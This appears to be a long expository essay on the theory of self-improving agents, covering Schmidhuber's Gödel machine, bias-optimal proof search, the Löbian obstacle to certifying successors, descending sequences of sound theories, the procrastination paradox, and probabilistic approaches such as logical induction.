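For example, adding the axiom "T is inconsistent" to a consistent theory T gives a theory that is consistent but not sound. Suppose T contains true axioms about a machine and its environment, and the machine uses T with this extra axiom. The machine has an unlimited lifetime and one chance to choose between two programs. Its current program will earn 10 units in total. The other program lists the proofs in T one after another and earns 1,000 units if it reaches a contradiction, and nothing otherwise.

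The machine can prove from the extra axiom that the list contains a contradiction and that the second program will reach it after finitely many steps. It concludes that switching is worth 1,000 units, proves the target theorem and switches. But T is consistent, so the program searches forever and earns nothing. The axioms are consistent, as the Global Optimality Theorem requires, but the change has lower utility than waiting.

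Nobody would choose that axiom on purpose, but the example shows that the theorem needs a stronger condition than the stated one. The target theorems the machine proves must be true, which soundness guarantees.

For some statements, a theory's consistency is enough to ensure that what it proves is true. This holds for statements that a finite calculation can settle, such as that a program stops within 1,000 steps. A theory with modest arithmetic can prove the calculation's result, so if it is consistent it cannot also prove the opposite. It also holds for general claims when a finite calculation can check each case, such as that the new subroutine always gives the same answer as the old one. If the two differed on some input, the theory could prove that they differ there, so a consistent theory could not prove that they always agree. Consistency is not enough for the claim that an unlimited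 search will eventually succeed, because no finite number of failures refutes it.

In the example of the faster subroutine, consistency is therefore enough for the claims about identical results and halved running time. It isn't enough for the claim about reward, even if the machine has a fixed lifetime, because the environment axioms may be consistent but false. For example, a robot's designer might include an axiom that a certain depot has fuel. The robot can then prove that it should rewrite its policy to drive there, and it will run out of fuel if the depot is empty.

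Discovering the mistake can make things worse. If the robot sees that the depot is empty and records this as a theorem, its theory becomes inconsistent, and the target theorem becomes provable for every rewrite, including harmful ones. Schmidhuber points out that probabilities avoid some of these problems. If the axiom gives the depot a 99.8% chance of having fuel, finding it empty is unlikely but doesn't contradict the axiom. However, if the 99.8% figure is wrong, the machine's estimate of which rewrite is better can be wrong too.

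### The cost of finding a proof

A machine that lists all possible proofs in order of length needs exponentially more time to find longer proofs. Schmidhuber proposes a better starting method, bias-optimal proof search. It tests short programs that write proofs, since a short program can write a long proof if the proof has a regular pattern. Each program's share of the time depends on a probability fixed in advance, the "bias" in the name. In the simplest case, a program of *n* bits gets a share of 2^−*n*.

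The search runs in phases, each with about twice as much time as the one before. In phase *i*, it tries every technique whose share is at least 2^−*i*. It runs each one for a number of steps equal to 2^*i* times its share, then undoes its effects before moving on. No technique can hold up the others by running forever, and every technique eventually gets as much time as it needs.

Suppose the shortest technique that works is 40 bits long, which is eight instructions in a language with 32 to choose from. It gets 2^−40 of the search time, or about one part in 1.1 trillion. If it takes one millisecond to write its proof, the search has to run for about 1.1 billion seconds, or 35 years, before the proof is finished. For a 50-bit technique that takes the same millisecond, the search has to run for almost 36,000 years.

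Schmidhuber proves that the search is nevertheless optimal in a sense computer scientists often use. If some technique solves problems of difficulty *k* in *f*(*k*) steps, the search solves them in at most a constant times *f*(*k*) steps. The constant doesn't grow with *k*, but for a 40-bit technique it is at least a trillion.

Schmidhuber criticizes earlier universal methods for hiding constants of this kind, which he says typically exceed 10^1000. A technique of about 3,300 bits, the length of 415 characters of text, would cause a slowdown that large. He sees the Gödel machine as better because it can rewrite its own searcher and so remove the constant. But the original searcher has to find the first rewrite, so the full slowdown applies at least once.

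Later searches can take less time. After a success, the machine can spend half its time on techniques that begin with the one that worked. If the next proof needs that technique plus 10 more bits, the new technique gets one part in 2,048 of the time, instead of one part in 2^50. The designer can also add useful theorems as axioms so the searcher doesn't have to rediscover them. Schmidhuber leaves open which ones to add.

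All this assumes that a proof exists. Schmidhuber says that how hard a target theorem is to prove depends on the axioms and on the task, which the environment and the utility function define. Some are trivial to prove. Suppose the machine starts with a policy that spends a very long time on preparation, in an environment that gives a reward whenever the machine presses a lever. A few lines can prove that it should stop preparing and press the lever. In other cases no proof is possible, and usually nobody knows in advance which kind of case it is.

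The machine ignores any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber argues that if there is no provably good way to rewrite the original program, humans won't find one either. That is true of provably good rewrites, but engineers routinely adopt changes because they worked in trials. A Gödel machine could never change in an environment where trial and error would produce a long chain of better systems.

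### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, turned from the theory to how to build the machine. Bas Steunebrink described the progress of this work in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (MIRI, 2013). He had built Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change its own source code, its variables and its list of tasks in progress. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program could start such an inspection at any of about 50 million moments per second. A program could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash the underlying system.

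The project still lacked the part that makes a Gödel machine different from other self-modifying programs. Steunebrink was working on a formal description, inside a program, of what each of the system's instructions does. This corresponds to the hardware axioms, so the project had not yet completed the first of the six groups of axioms. He told MIRI that theorem provers usually assume that what they reason about stays the same while they work, whereas a Gödel machine has to reason about running code that includes the theorem prover. He said another possible hurdle was Löb's theorem, which makes it hard for a machine to trust a successor that reasons the same way.

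Steunebrink doubted that one could program such an "ultimate algorithm", start it and wait, so he was also working on systems that people would raise gradually, like children, with tests and corrections. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system named after Schmidhuber's design, uses tests instead of proofs.

### What machine-checked mathematics changes

One common question Schmidhuber answered about the design was whether automated theorem proving was too hard, since AI systems of the time could not prove nontrivial theorems without human help. That objection is now much weaker, because in 2026 AI agents wrote complete proofs of two famous theorems in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

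The first was Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of Claude took 11 days and produced about six billion tokens, each a word or part of one. The finished proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, or roughly 200,000 tokens of output per theorem.

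The company Axiom Math then used dozens of agents to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the agents took 24 days and wrote 43.1 million lines. They had to depart noticeably from the published proof in 34 places, although most of the errors they found were minor.

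In both projects the agents were translating known proofs. The Next Web reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem thinks we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result, only about what formalization can now do. A Gödel machine would have to find new proofs, and those have become cheaper too. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of less than $2,000 per problem for ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade. He notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it spent money on without solving them. That number matters for a Gödel machine because failed searches use up part of its lifetime.

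These systems are language models that have learned from a great deal of existing mathematics, and they don't use bias-optimal search. A Gödel machine's designer can start with any proof searcher, including one of these, so calculations such as the one with 40 bits no longer show that finding proofs must take too long. AI systems could probably now find many proofs that new code gives the same results as old code in fewer steps, since such proofs are ordinary mathematics.

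Getting from faster code to higher expected reward in a partly known world is harder. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which don't depend on facts about the world, but a target theorem also needs axioms about the environment. More computing power makes it easier to derive consequences from these environment axioms, but it doesn't make them true. Someone has to observe the environment to check them, and past observations don't establish that it will behave the same way after the rewrite.

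Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns whole numbers that stay the same however long a proof takes, a target theorem refers to a moment that may pass before the proof is ready. It also compares two entire futures of the machine, including everything the machine's own searcher would find. The environment may have far more computing power than the machine, and then the machine cannot simulate it and has to rely on general rules about how it behaves.

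A machine that acts on proofs also depends on its proof checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug the security company found in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The bug let the company write a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, short enough to fit in a margin, that Lean marked as correct. This gives no reason to doubt the theorem, and Lean's developers have fixed the bug. But a similar flaw would be especially dangerous in a Gödel machine that used bias-optimal search, because that search gives the most time to the shortest techniques. It would probably reach a short false proof long before a genuine one of millions of lines, and the same flaw could then make the checker certify any rewrite.

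## The Löbian obstacle: why an agent cannot certify its equal by proof

If a Gödel machine wants to replace itself with another machine that acts on proofs, it has to prove something about proofs its successor has not yet found. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* that the most straightforward approach fails. A consistent theory cannot prove in general that its own proofs lead to true conclusions, so an agent that reasons in such a theory cannot certify a successor that reasons in the same one. They called this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

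The "tiling" in their title refers to a repeating pattern. An agent tiles if it approves successors much like itself, which approve successors much like themselves, so its properties, including its goal, persist.

### An agent that acts only on proof

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's basic model, the environment is closed (nothing enters from outside), known (the agent has a complete description of it) and deterministic (each state can lead to only one next state). The agent performs an action only after proving in some theory T that the action reaches its goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that such an agent doesn't maximize utility, because it looks only for an action that it can prove will succeed. One of its possible actions is to build another agent.

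In one of their examples, the goal is that two registers, which are places in a computer's memory, hold numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. An agent working alone can prove that 2 and 6 have this property and write them down. Suppose that it builds a successor to do the job instead, and that the successor writes a pair of numbers only after proving in T that the pair is right. The agent would like to reason as follows:

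1. The successor will write a pair only if T proves that the pair adds up to 8 and multiplies to 12.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore any pair the successor writes will add up to 8 and multiply to 12.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The model treats doing nothing as harmless, so the agent doesn't have to show that the successor will find a pair. The agent has trouble establishing the second step.

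The agent could avoid that step by working out in advance which pair the successor will write, but then it would already have done the successor's work. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want an agent to be able to approve a successor without predicting its exact actions, since a successor whose actions the agent can all predict is hardly smarter than the agent. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

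Without such a prediction, the agent has to rule out every wrong pair, for example 3 and 5. T proves that 3 × 5 is 15. But to be sure that the successor will never write 3 and 5, the agent needs T to prove that T contains no proof of 3 × 5 = 12. An inconsistent theory would contain such a proof, so showing that T contains none amounts to proving that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

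With the registers, the successor could avoid the obstacle by adding and multiplying the two numbers before writing them, and the agent could prove that this check rejects every wrong pair. The obstacle matters for goals that no calculation can confirm at the moment of acting, such as ensuring that a reactor never overheats, because the successor must then rely on its proof alone.

### Löb's theorem

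In this field, a theory T "trusts" a theory T′ about a statement if T proves "if T′ proves the statement, then it is true". By Gödel's theorem, a consistent theory cannot trust itself about every statement. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows more strongly that T can trust itself about a statement φ only if T already proves φ, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) points out.

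The proof uses three facts about any consistent theory with enough arithmetic. We can write □A for "T proves A".

- If T proves A, then T also proves □A, because it can check the proof of A line by line.
- T can prove that proofs combine: if T proves "if A, then B" and also proves A, then it proves B.
- T can prove the first fact about itself: if □A, then □□A.

Now suppose that T trusts itself about φ, meaning that it proves "if □φ, then φ". Let L be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "if □L, then φ". L refers to itself, which is legitimate for much the same reason that a program can print its own code. The first four steps can be carried out in T.

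1. Suppose that T proves L. Since L is equivalent to "if □L, then φ", T proves that as well.
2. By the third fact, T also proves □L.
3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of φ, so □φ holds.
4. T trusts itself about φ, so φ is true. Everything since step 1 rested on the supposition that T proves L, so T has now established "if □L, then φ".
5. But that statement is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
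6. By the first fact, T proves □L.
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", then trusting T about φ means believing that T never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second theorem.

In the register example, T can prove that if it proves 2 × 6 = 12, then 2 × 6 = 12, but only because it can prove that equation anyway. If T could prove the same conditional for 3 × 5 = 12, it would also prove 3 × 5 = 12, which is false. The agent wanted a guarantee that covers every pair before anyone has checked them, and no consistent theory can prove that guarantee about itself.

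*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives a version with an assistant instead of a successor. A machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory and reports whenever it proves a statement A that would permit the machine to act. The machine can conclude from the report that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it can already conclude that the check will succeed. The same problem applies to the machine's own reasoning. It might have a short proof that a proof of A exists, while the proof of A itself is too long for any computer to write out.

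An assistant can at least hand over its proofs for checking. A successor may find its proofs long after the original agent has gone.

### Two assumptions about the world and one about logic

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a more flexible agent that can be uncertain about its environment. It has a fallback policy, which might be to do nothing, and a capable but not fully trusted component called the suggester. The suggester proposes an action and a proof of a target theorem, which states that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and otherwise follows the fallback.

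Suppose the suggester proposes to replace the agent with a new one built on the same plan. Fallenstein and Soares show that the agent can prove this is acceptable if it can make three assumptions:

| Assumption | Subject |
|---|---|
| The action really installs the new agent, and its value is the average, over everything that may happen next, of what the new agent then achieves | The world |
| If the new agent always followed its own fallback, it would do at least as well as the old fallback | The world |
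| Whatever the new agent's theory proves is true | Logic |

For example, suppose the old fallback is worth 50 units. By the second assumption, the new fallback is worth at least 50. The new agent departs from its fallback only after proving that the departure does no harm, and by the third assumption the proof is right. So the new agent achieves at least 50 units. By the first assumption, the replacement is worth what the new agent achieves, so it is also worth at least 50.

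The first assumption also allows for accidents that break down the boundary between agent and environment, such as when something in the environment damages the agent's hardware. It includes a probability that this happens and a value for the outcome if it does.

Engineers can test the two assumptions about the world, at least roughly, by installing an update on a spare machine and running the new fallback policy. They cannot test the third this way because it is a mathematical claim, and the old agent cannot prove it if both agents use the same consistent theory.

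An agent that overcame the logical difficulty would still depend on the other two assumptions. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic isn't a good tool for reasoning about the physical environment, although they think it suits reasoning about source code. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects more broadly that "logical certainty is an illusion", because even an agent that relies on proof must start from assumptions about which environments are likely.

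### Chains of weaker theories

The agent can prove the third assumption if its successor uses a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares start with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and call it T₀. T₁ contains ZFC plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can certify a successor that uses T₆, which can certify one that uses T₅. The chain reaches T₀ after seven rewrites, and this method cannot justify an eighth.

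Starting with a theory T_ω that trusts every numbered theory makes the chain longer, but it still ends, because the labels are ordinals and any decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. Samuel Alexander later used descending ordinals to prove a more general theorem about what a certified successor can know.

ZFC itself allows a similar chain. It has infinitely many axioms and can prove the consistency of any finite set of them. An agent that uses ZFC could therefore certify a successor that uses a large finite set, at least for claims where consistency guarantees truth. The set could be large enough for that successor to certify one with a smaller set, and so on. As in Black's countdown from ω, the first agent can make the chain as long as it likes but has to choose a finite length.

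Each step down also reduces mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new heads after each cut by a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard theory of the counting numbers, can prove this for hydras of any one height. It can even prove that it has such a proof for every height. But it cannot prove the single statement that covers all heights. That statement becomes provable if we add the assumption that whatever PA proves is true. If an agent using this stronger theory hands its work to a successor using PA, the successor cannot prove that theorem.

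Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a theory could avoid this gap by always concluding a general statement once it has proved that it can prove every case. Weaver shows that no consistent theory T of the relevant kind can. His argument uses the statement "the number *g* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can show that it proves this for every *g*, because either *g* encodes no such proof, and a calculation confirms it, or *g* does encode one, and then T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then conclude the general statement, it would have proved its own consistency.

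### The button that is never pressed

Adding the missing trust as an axiom does not solve the problem. A theory that contains PA or ZFC and an axiom that its own theorems are true is inconsistent by Löb's theorem, so an agent using it could approve any rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares use a story they call the procrastination paradox to argue that the problem is more than a quirk of formal proof.

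An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same situation the next day with the same code. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way and that waiting does no harm, so it waits. Since every later day is the same, it never presses the button.

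The agent's mistake is to trust tomorrow's argument, which depends on the next day's argument, and so on without end. An agent that uses ZFC cannot assume that tomorrow's proofs will be right, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. An agent with too little self-trust refuses harmless rewrites, while one with too much approves putting off its goal forever. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls these two dangers conservatism and inconsistency.

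Readers of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, pointed out that the paradox has hidden conditions too. One objected that the chain of arguments has no base case. If the agent had to press the button within 30 days, the agent on the last day could not leave it to a later one, and all the earlier agents could safely rely on that. Another reader doubted that such endless postponement could happen in real life. The reply was that a person sees immediately, even with unlimited time, that someone has to press the button, so a formal agent that misses this hasn't captured human reasoning.

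The post also mentions a remedy, which is to give little weight to events in the distant future. If pressing the button is worth 1 today, 0.9 tomorrow and 0.81 the day after, waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the agent should press now. The paradox therefore arises only with an unlimited future and a goal for which delay doesn't reduce the value achieved. An agent trying to cure a disease wouldn't meet the second condition if it lost value with each day of delay.

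### Trusting the next theory instead of one's own

A solution has to let the agent trust an endless series of rewrites without letting it trust itself. One idea is to number the theories upward and have each trust the next, so that T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on without end. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, although the definition looks circular because each theory depends on the one after it.

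The simplest form of this sequence is still inconsistent. The theories differ only in their subscripts, so T₀ can prove that adding 1 to every subscript in a T₀ proof turns it into a T₁ proof. Since T₀ also proves that T₁'s theorems are true, it can prove that its own theorems are true, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the sequence by having T*ₙ* trust T*ₙ*₊₁ provided that the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. T*ₙ* can check this condition for any particular number by calculation, but it cannot prove it for all numbers, because that would prove ZFC consistent. This blocks the argument about adding 1 everywhere, which would need the condition to hold for every number from *n* up.

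The repaired theories are consistent but unsound. T₀ can prove that if the condition held for every number, T₀ would be inconsistent, and it therefore proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZFC. This is false if ZFC is consistent. The agent could therefore make the same mistake as the machine in the earlier example, which gave up its income to search for a nonexistent contradiction.

Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found a sequence of sound theories by requiring only that each theory prove the next consistent, which is weaker than requiring it to prove that all the next theory's theorems are true. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* defines T*ₙ* as PA plus the axiom that if *n* does not encode a contradiction in ZFC, then T*ₙ*₊₁ is consistent.

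To see why the sequence is consistent, suppose first that ZFC contains a contradiction, and let *n* be the smallest number that encodes one. The axiom of T*ₙ* then has a false condition and adds nothing, so T*ₙ* is just PA. T*ₙ*₋₁ is PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, and so on down to T₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, so it can prove that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

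Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could then prove that T₀ is inconsistent, and from that prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC can do this only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too, and so are the other theories. If T₁ were inconsistent, for example, T₀ would prove that it is, but T₀ also proves that T₁ is consistent, so T₀ would be inconsistent. The extra axioms are therefore all true, and the whole sequence is sound.

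This restricted trust is enough for goals of the form "this never happens", as long as a calculation can settle what happens up to any given time. A proof that such a goal is met is then reliable if the theory it uses is consistent, as with the claim that a new subroutine always matches the old one. Since T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, an agent reasoning in T₀ can accept a T₁ proof that a reactor never overheats. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", which assumes that the world is computable, so that a calculation can establish whether it still exists at a given time.

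A goal like pressing the button someday isn't of this form. The agent avoids the paradox partly because its trust doesn't cover such promises.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximize reward, if later rewards count for less. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and successive periods have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After ten periods, all remaining rewards are worth at most 1/1,024. To show that a new plan is at least as good as the old one, the agent can show that, for every pair of dates, the new plan's reward up to the first date, plus the most it could earn afterwards, is at least the old plan's reward up to the second date. Each comparison takes only a finite calculation, so the claim has the form the method requires. The method doesn't cover a claim that the new plan is strictly better, which amounts to claiming that a search will find a gap between the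 plans that later rewards can't close.

Each successor is weaker than the one before, because T*ₙ* proves everything that T*ₙ*₊₁ proves and also that T*ₙ*₊₁ is consistent. But logicians measure a theory's strength with an ordinal, and in this sequence the ordinal never rises and can fall only finitely many times, so all theories beyond some point have the same ordinal. An agent that starts there can have any number of successors of similar mathematical strength.

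Logicians had studied such sequences before anyone applied them to AI. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with a proof that a computer can list an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent. By the same result, PA cannot prove, for any such sequence, that every theory in it proves the next consistent. Each agent can certify its own successor, but certifying the entire chain requires assumptions beyond PA.

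Łełyk and Walsh also describe how far the trust can extend. A computer can list some sequences in which each theory trusts the next about claims that something will eventually happen, and no theory proves a false claim of this kind. But the trust in such sequences cannot extend to all claims that something will hold permanently from some point on, such as that a reactor will eventually stop overheating for good, unless some of the theories are wrong about such claims. Łełyk and Walsh found sequences in which the trust extends further, but a computer cannot list their theories in the ordinary way.

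### Other ways around the theorem

Another of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions uses a single theory with an unspecified number *k*. If *k* is greater than 0, whatever the theory proves is true once *k* − 1 replaces *k*. The theory doesn't determine the value of *k*, and it is consistent whatever that value is. When a successor proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, its maker concludes that the action is safe for *k* − 1 steps. Trust still shrinks with each generation, but the designers know that *k* can be as large as they like. It is unclear what *k* would represent to a real agent.

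In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related scheme, model polymorphism, in the theorem prover HOL. Outside experts assessed their paper and two others in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

A programmer could also change the rule for acting. In Weaver's example, the machine would act on a proof that A is provable just as it acts on a proof of A. This fixes the case of the assistant, but the machine might prove "A is true or A is provable" without proving either half. The rule wouldn't let it act then, even though either half would support the action.

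Weaver's own proposal adds a notion of assertibility, where a statement is assertible if it has a perfect justification. The enlarged system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. If the arithmetic it starts from is sound, it never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible, so a programmer can safely let the machine act on assertible statements of arithmetic. However, the system cannot infer A from "A is assertible" in general, because adding that inference as an axiom would lead to a contradiction. It also cannot assume that every statement mentioning assertibility is either true or false.

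*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead drops an assumption that Löb's proof uses, the third fact about provability. Its agents know only true things but don't always know whether they know something, so Löb's theorem no longer follows. This may describe people well, since they are often unsure what they know. But the third fact holds for formal proof in a theory such as PA, so an agent that needs formal proofs cannot drop it.

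### Whether the obstacle applies to Gödel machines

Fallenstein and Soares argue that it does. They describe a Gödel machine as an agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. If it considers a rewrite that checks proofs with the same theory, it cannot prove that theory consistent. It could limit itself to rewrites with weaker theories, but then its chain of rewrites would be limited in the same way as that of the agent with seven rewrites.

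They describe a second problem. Schmidhuber's target theorem requires switching to be strictly better than not switching. Since the machine cannot prove that its theory is consistent, it can't rule out finding a contradiction if it carries on without switching. It could then use the contradiction to "prove" that any rewrite is good, and by luck it might pick the best one. The machine therefore cannot prove that a proposed change is better than carrying on.

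One reply is that a Gödel machine doesn't need to prove its theory consistent, because it compares the rewrite directly with the status quo and both use the same theory. Suppose the faster subroutine in Schmidhuber's example frees cycles that all go to the policy, while the proof searcher keeps its old schedule. The old and new versions would find the same proofs at the same moments and make the same later changes, including any bad ones. The machine therefore only has to prove that the extra cycles earn some reward.

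The reply works for changes like this one, but not for every change to the proof searcher. A faster searcher would reach any contradiction sooner, and the machine would have to compare two futures that it cannot predict. The reply also has the odd result that the machine might accept a small change to its own code but refuse to build a separate machine with exactly that code and hand over control, because it would have to decide again whether to trust the separate machine.

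A simpler design keeps the proof searcher fixed and lets it rewrite only the program that acts in the world. The searcher can find many speedups for that program without proving anything about its own reliability, but the searcher itself never improves. Installing a program that also acted on proofs in the same theory would raise the obstacle again.

Schmidhuber traced the machine's inability to adopt unprovable improvements to Gödel's work on self-referential formulas. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) quotes his remark that even unlimited computing resources would not remove this limit. Better theorem provers don't remove the Löbian obstacle either, because Löb's theorem shows that the proof the agent needs does not exist in a consistent theory.

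### Certifying and building

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's result is about one way of approving a successor, which is to demand proof. A better successor may exist, and the agent may have its complete code, but under this rule the agent cannot switch to it. An agent with a different rule could install the same code and see how it performs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not claim that the difficulty will prevent anyone from building AI, or prevent AI from improving itself.

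People outside the chain may also be able to certify what the agent cannot. Mathematicians can prove in ZFC that PA is consistent, so they could approve a PA agent's plan to build another PA agent even though the agent has no such proof. They would be relying on ZFC, but people already rely on it for most of mathematics.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a similar distinction using a different theorem. It defines general intelligence by performance across a distribution of tasks, most of which the system has never seen, and shows that a system with limited resources cannot in general verify that it or its successor meets this definition. The system may still improve on every measured task.

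An argument from the Löbian obstacle to the impossibility of an intelligence explosion would therefore need the extra premise that systems will build successors only after a proof of this kind. Developers don't follow such a rule today. The result matters more to people who want a guarantee that a system's goals will survive many rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving systems to use some kind of formal logic when they need very high confidence in a successor's code, and think that similar problems will probably arise in frameworks without formal proofs. They point out that one system used probabilities to avoid the obstacle but ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. However, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle itself doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport recount in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

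## Trusting a successor by probability instead of proof

Armstrong observed that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, because an agent that assigns probabilities to statements can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a low probability. A consistent theory, by contrast, cannot prove that it never proves 0 = 1. Suppose the agent knows that it assigns at least 95% to anything it can prove, and that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 100%. It can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it knows that it assigns 0 = 1 at most 5%. It can therefore prove "if I assign 0 = 1 at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because the condition never holds. If Löb's theorem carried over to probabilities, the agent would also have to prove 0 = 1, which it doesn't.

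Löb's own proof relies on the fact that if T proves a statement, T also proves that it proves the statement. The proof fails for probabilities because the corresponding fact holds only with a small loss, and the proof works only if the loss is zero. An agent that assigns a statement a probability of at least 90% can be sure that it assigns more than 89.9%, or more than 89.99%, but not that it assigns at least 90%.

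This removes an obstacle but doesn't show that any agent will trust its successor, and Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong had no result showing that one would. They want such a result to satisfy the Vingean principle, which requires the agent to base its trust on the successor's general properties rather than on a prediction of its actions. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to expect strong play.

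### Probabilities in place of truth

An agent that reasons about its own beliefs, or those of a similar successor, needs a way to say whether they are true. Alfred Tarski's 1936 undefinability theorem seems to rule this out. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own statements, because it could then form the sentence "this sentence is not true". In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability and let the agent know its own probabilities only approximately. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called this approach a "loophole".

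An agent that knew its exact probabilities could not settle on one for the sentence "I assign this sentence a probability below 30%". If it assigned 29%, the sentence would be true and the agent should raise its probability to 100%, but if it assigned 30%, the sentence would be false and the agent should lower it to 0%. The agent described by Christiano and his coauthors knows its probabilities to within any margin above zero, but not exactly. It assigns the sentence almost exactly 30%, and considers it about 30% likely that the exact figure is slightly below 30%. They proved that such a consistent assignment of probabilities exists, but nobody can feasibly compute it.

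The procrastination problem returned in this framework. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows how, using a related model in which agents consult an oracle. The oracle gives probabilities for what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each day's agent must press a button if the oracle gives less than a 100% chance that a later agent will press it. Otherwise, the agent may do as it likes.

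Suppose that on Monday the oracle gives a probability below 100% that someone will press the button after Monday. The chance that someone presses it after Tuesday must then also be below 100%, so Tuesday's agent has to press it. But then the oracle should have given 100% on Monday. The only consistent answer is therefore 100% every day. With that answer no agent ever has to press the button, so the oracle can keep giving 100% forever even though no one ever presses it.

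### What logical induction proves

Another problem with ordinary probability theory arises when a successor can think longer than its maker. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that obeys the rule must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit. Such an agent cannot expect its successor to work out anything about π that the agent doesn't already know.

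*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that can be uncertain about such facts. It assigns probabilities to statements and revises them every day while a theorem prover slowly lists theorems. Each probability acts as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The program is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is polynomial-time if the time a computer needs to work it out on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

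For example, if a statement and its negation both cost 40 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents and be sure of getting $1, even without knowing what the statement means. If the program kept making this mistake, the trader's profits would have no limit, so a logical inductor has to learn to avoid it.

The program simulates a growing collection of traders and sets each day's prices so that their combined trades earn almost nothing. This works only if traders change their orders gradually as prices change. For example, if traders bought the sentence "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today" at any price below 50 cents and switched abruptly to selling at 50, no price would balance their orders. If they shifted gradually from buying to selling, some price very close to 50 cents would balance them.

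A logical inductor's probability for a statement approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to assign later, but a reasoner can match that average without trusting its future self. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, imagine a reasoner that assigns 50% to a statement and expects its future self to discover the answer and then believe the opposite. It expects to assign 0% if the statement is true and 100% if it is false, which still averages to 50%.

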